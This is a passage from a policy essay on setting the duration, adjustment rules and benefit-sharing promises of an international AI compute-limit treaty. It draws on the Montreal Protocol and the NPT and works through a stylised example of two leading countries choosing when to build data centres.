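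Adjustment also works only within the categories a treaty already covers. When members of the Montreal Protocol wanted to limit hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate, they needed a full amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations before they adopted it in October 2016. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 members had ratified it. An AI agreement that limited only training could have the same problem if developers found ways to make models dangerous by letting them compute longer when answering a question. It would be better to define the limits broadly at the start.

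Ozone was also an easier subject for a treaty because industry had substitutes for many of the banned chemicals. A company barred from training a more capable AI model would have no obvious substitute for it.

An adjustable limit is still a better answer to fast progress than an end date, because a failed vote leaves the last limit in force. That limit kept its full effect for CFCs, but an AI limit would weaken as algorithms improved, so doing nothing would favour whoever wanted looser rules. Drafters could prevent this by making the limit fall automatically each year unless members voted otherwise. The Montreal Protocol also schedules reductions years in advance.

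Even this would work only for a while. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. They point out that such a limit would have to be divided by three every year to keep the same level of control. It would fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for individual computers. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also need some limits on research.

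### Preparing for the end date

American officials argued in 1967 that states would use the last years of a temporary treaty to prepare for its end. In the example of the two neighbours, the best time to start preparing was when the time left equalled the time preparation took. Finke's two building times, 4 and 12 months, are among the fastest for a large data centre. A developer that could build that fast would therefore wait until the last year of a five-year AI agreement to start, though slower builders would start sooner. Building the means to make a bomb takes much longer, so a short term looks less dangerous for AI than for nuclear weapons.

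That is true of data centres but less true of chips and research. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand so they can hide some from inspectors. A state that expected a ban to end would have a similar reason to stockpile them, and it could start at any time. Research could begin on the first day. It needs little equipment, and its results would last even if members renewed the agreement. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

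A lapse in an AI agreement would also be harder to repair, which is a better argument for permanence than any that supporters of the NPT had in 1995. When the five-year American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles expired in 1977, both governments kept observing it and little changed. But an AI developer could use a gap of a few months to train a dangerous model. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett says the finished model could run on a small cluster. The largest models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Other governments could never be sure that the developer had deleted every copy.

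An AI agreement, however, could forbid much of the preparation for breaking it. Kranich had told Italy that nobody could police a ban on preparing to make nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips and restricting the relevant research. They acknowledge a remaining danger, because a government that broke the agreement openly would already have the chips it needed. If members dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

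### Promises that members can measure

The non-nuclear states received a promise of disarmament without numbers, and Decision 2 added only one deadline. Miotti's draft would repeat the mistake. It requires members to work "in good-faith" towards sharing the benefits of safe AI but sets no amount, date or test. Its article on an AI arms race closely follows Article VI of the NPT but leaves out even the phrase "at an early date". Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to computing facilities, but also don't say how much.

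The Montreal Protocol shows how to be more exact. Its richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which must cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

The Protocol also allows a developing country that cannot meet its obligations because money or technology has not arrived to notify the other members, who must take up the matter at their next meeting. Until then, nobody can start compliance proceedings against it. This temporarily excuses a country that did not get the help it was promised, without putting the treaty at risk. The drafters of an AI agreement could include such a rule from the start.

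In an AI agreement, the leaders could promise the other members a share of their computing power. If the share were 5 per cent and inspectors were monitoring 2 million chips, the other members would be entitled to use 100,000 of them. The inspectors would already be counting chips, so they could easily tell if the other members received only 60,000.

Tying this promise to renewal would be a mistake under a common limit, because if members refused to renew, the limit would no longer bind the leaders that had broken the promise. It would be safer to forbid any increase in the training limit until those leaders had made up the shortfall. Excusing the other members from their duties, as the ozone treaty does, would put little pressure on the leaders if those members had no AI chips.

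A promise of a specific amount can still be ungenerous. Of the $695 million for the ozone fund, $335 million was carried over from earlier years. AI leaders could likewise meet such a promise by supplying their oldest chips, or by providing computing power while keeping their best models to themselves.

### One agreement under four clauses

This example compares four ways of setting the duration of the same agreement. The only real figures in it are the two building times that Finke considered when choosing a notice period.

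- Countries F and S lead in AI. F, the faster builder, can finish a large data centre in 4 months, and S needs 12. Both already own the chips.
- Another 18 members have no large data centres and receive computing time from the leaders.
- The agreement bans large training runs but allows members to build data centres.
- A member may leave on 12 months' notice, except where stated.
- If the limits end, the race costs F and S 100 units each. Every month that S is behind costs S another 20 units and gains F 20.
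- A data centre that stands idle because the agreement continues costs its owner 30 units.

| Clause | When S starts building | When F starts building | Who can extract concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, exit on 4 months' notice | Before anyone gives notice | On the day of notice | F |
| Unlimited, exit on 12 months' notice | On the day of notice | 8 months later | Nobody, to any great extent |
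| Five years, then lapse | Month 48 | Month 56 | F, if S has not started |
| Automatic renewal unless a majority objects | Only if it expects an objection | Only if it expects an objection | Nobody, to any great extent |
| Unlimited, with yearly votes on the limit | 12 months before a higher limit takes effect | 4 months before | Depends on the default rule |

Under an unlimited agreement, the notice period matters most. If F leaves on 4 months' notice, its data centre will be ready the day the notice ends, and S will be 8 months behind. F gains 160 units from its lead and loses 100 from the race, so its threat to leave is credible. S can protect itself only by keeping a data centre ready at all times. With 12 months' notice, S can finish in time, and F would gain nothing by leaving. A permanent agreement can therefore lead to constant preparation if its notice period is shorter than the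 slower leader's building time. Finke preferred 4 months because of the danger that an outsider would catch up, and drafters would have to decide which danger was greater.

Suppose the five-year clause requires both F and S to agree to renew, and the conference meets in month 54. F will know the result before it needs to spend anything, but S must decide in month 48 whether to build. If S waits for the conference and the agreement lapses, it will be 6 months behind F and lose an extra 120 units. If it builds early and the agreement continues, it wastes 30. Building early is better for S if the chance of a lapse is above 20 per cent.

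F's bargaining power depends on that choice. If S has waited, F would gain 120 units from a lapse and lose 100, so it can refuse to renew unless S gives it something. If S has built, F would lose 100 and gain nothing, so S can ignore F's threat to refuse. Preparation by the slower country therefore makes a lapse less likely here, although it made a lapse more likely between the two neighbours. S would not have to gamble if the conference were held by month 48, but governments often leave such decisions to the last minute, as they did with New START.

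The other 18 members gain nothing from the end date. They could vote against renewal, but ending the agreement would free the two countries they most want to restrain. For the same reason, they are unlikely to provide the 11 objections needed to stop an automatic renewal. If the chance of a lapse under automatic renewal is 5 per cent, S has an expected loss of 6 units from waiting and 28.5 from building early, so it waits. The agreement is stable, but its limit still weakens every year.

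Suppose that changing the limit in a yearly vote takes two-thirds of the 20 members, including both leaders, F and S. That means 14 votes, so at least 12 of the other 18 members must agree. If the limit stays the same unless members lower it, F or S can get an effectively looser limit by voting no, and can ask for something in return for voting yes. If the limit falls to a third of its level each year unless members vote otherwise, anyone who wants a higher limit has to win over at least 12 of the 18, and those states could ask for more computing time in return.

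Their threat would be credible because refusing would leave the agreement in force. Egypt was in a similar position in 1995 when it threatened to ask for a vote. F and S could leave together if the others asked for too much, but neither would gain a lead over its rival by doing so. Of the four clauses, this is the only one that gives the 18 states real leverage.

The votes could still lead countries to start building early. If members raised the limit in month 60 with immediate effect, S would have to start building in month 48. With the ozone treaty's usual six-month delay, S would have to start in month 54, still before the vote. A 12-month delay would let both countries wait for the result.

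These results assume that a prohibited training run needs a large new building. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,000 chips would be enough, and either country could install them within weeks. F would then have almost no advantage in speed, and S would have more to fear from chips that F had hidden.
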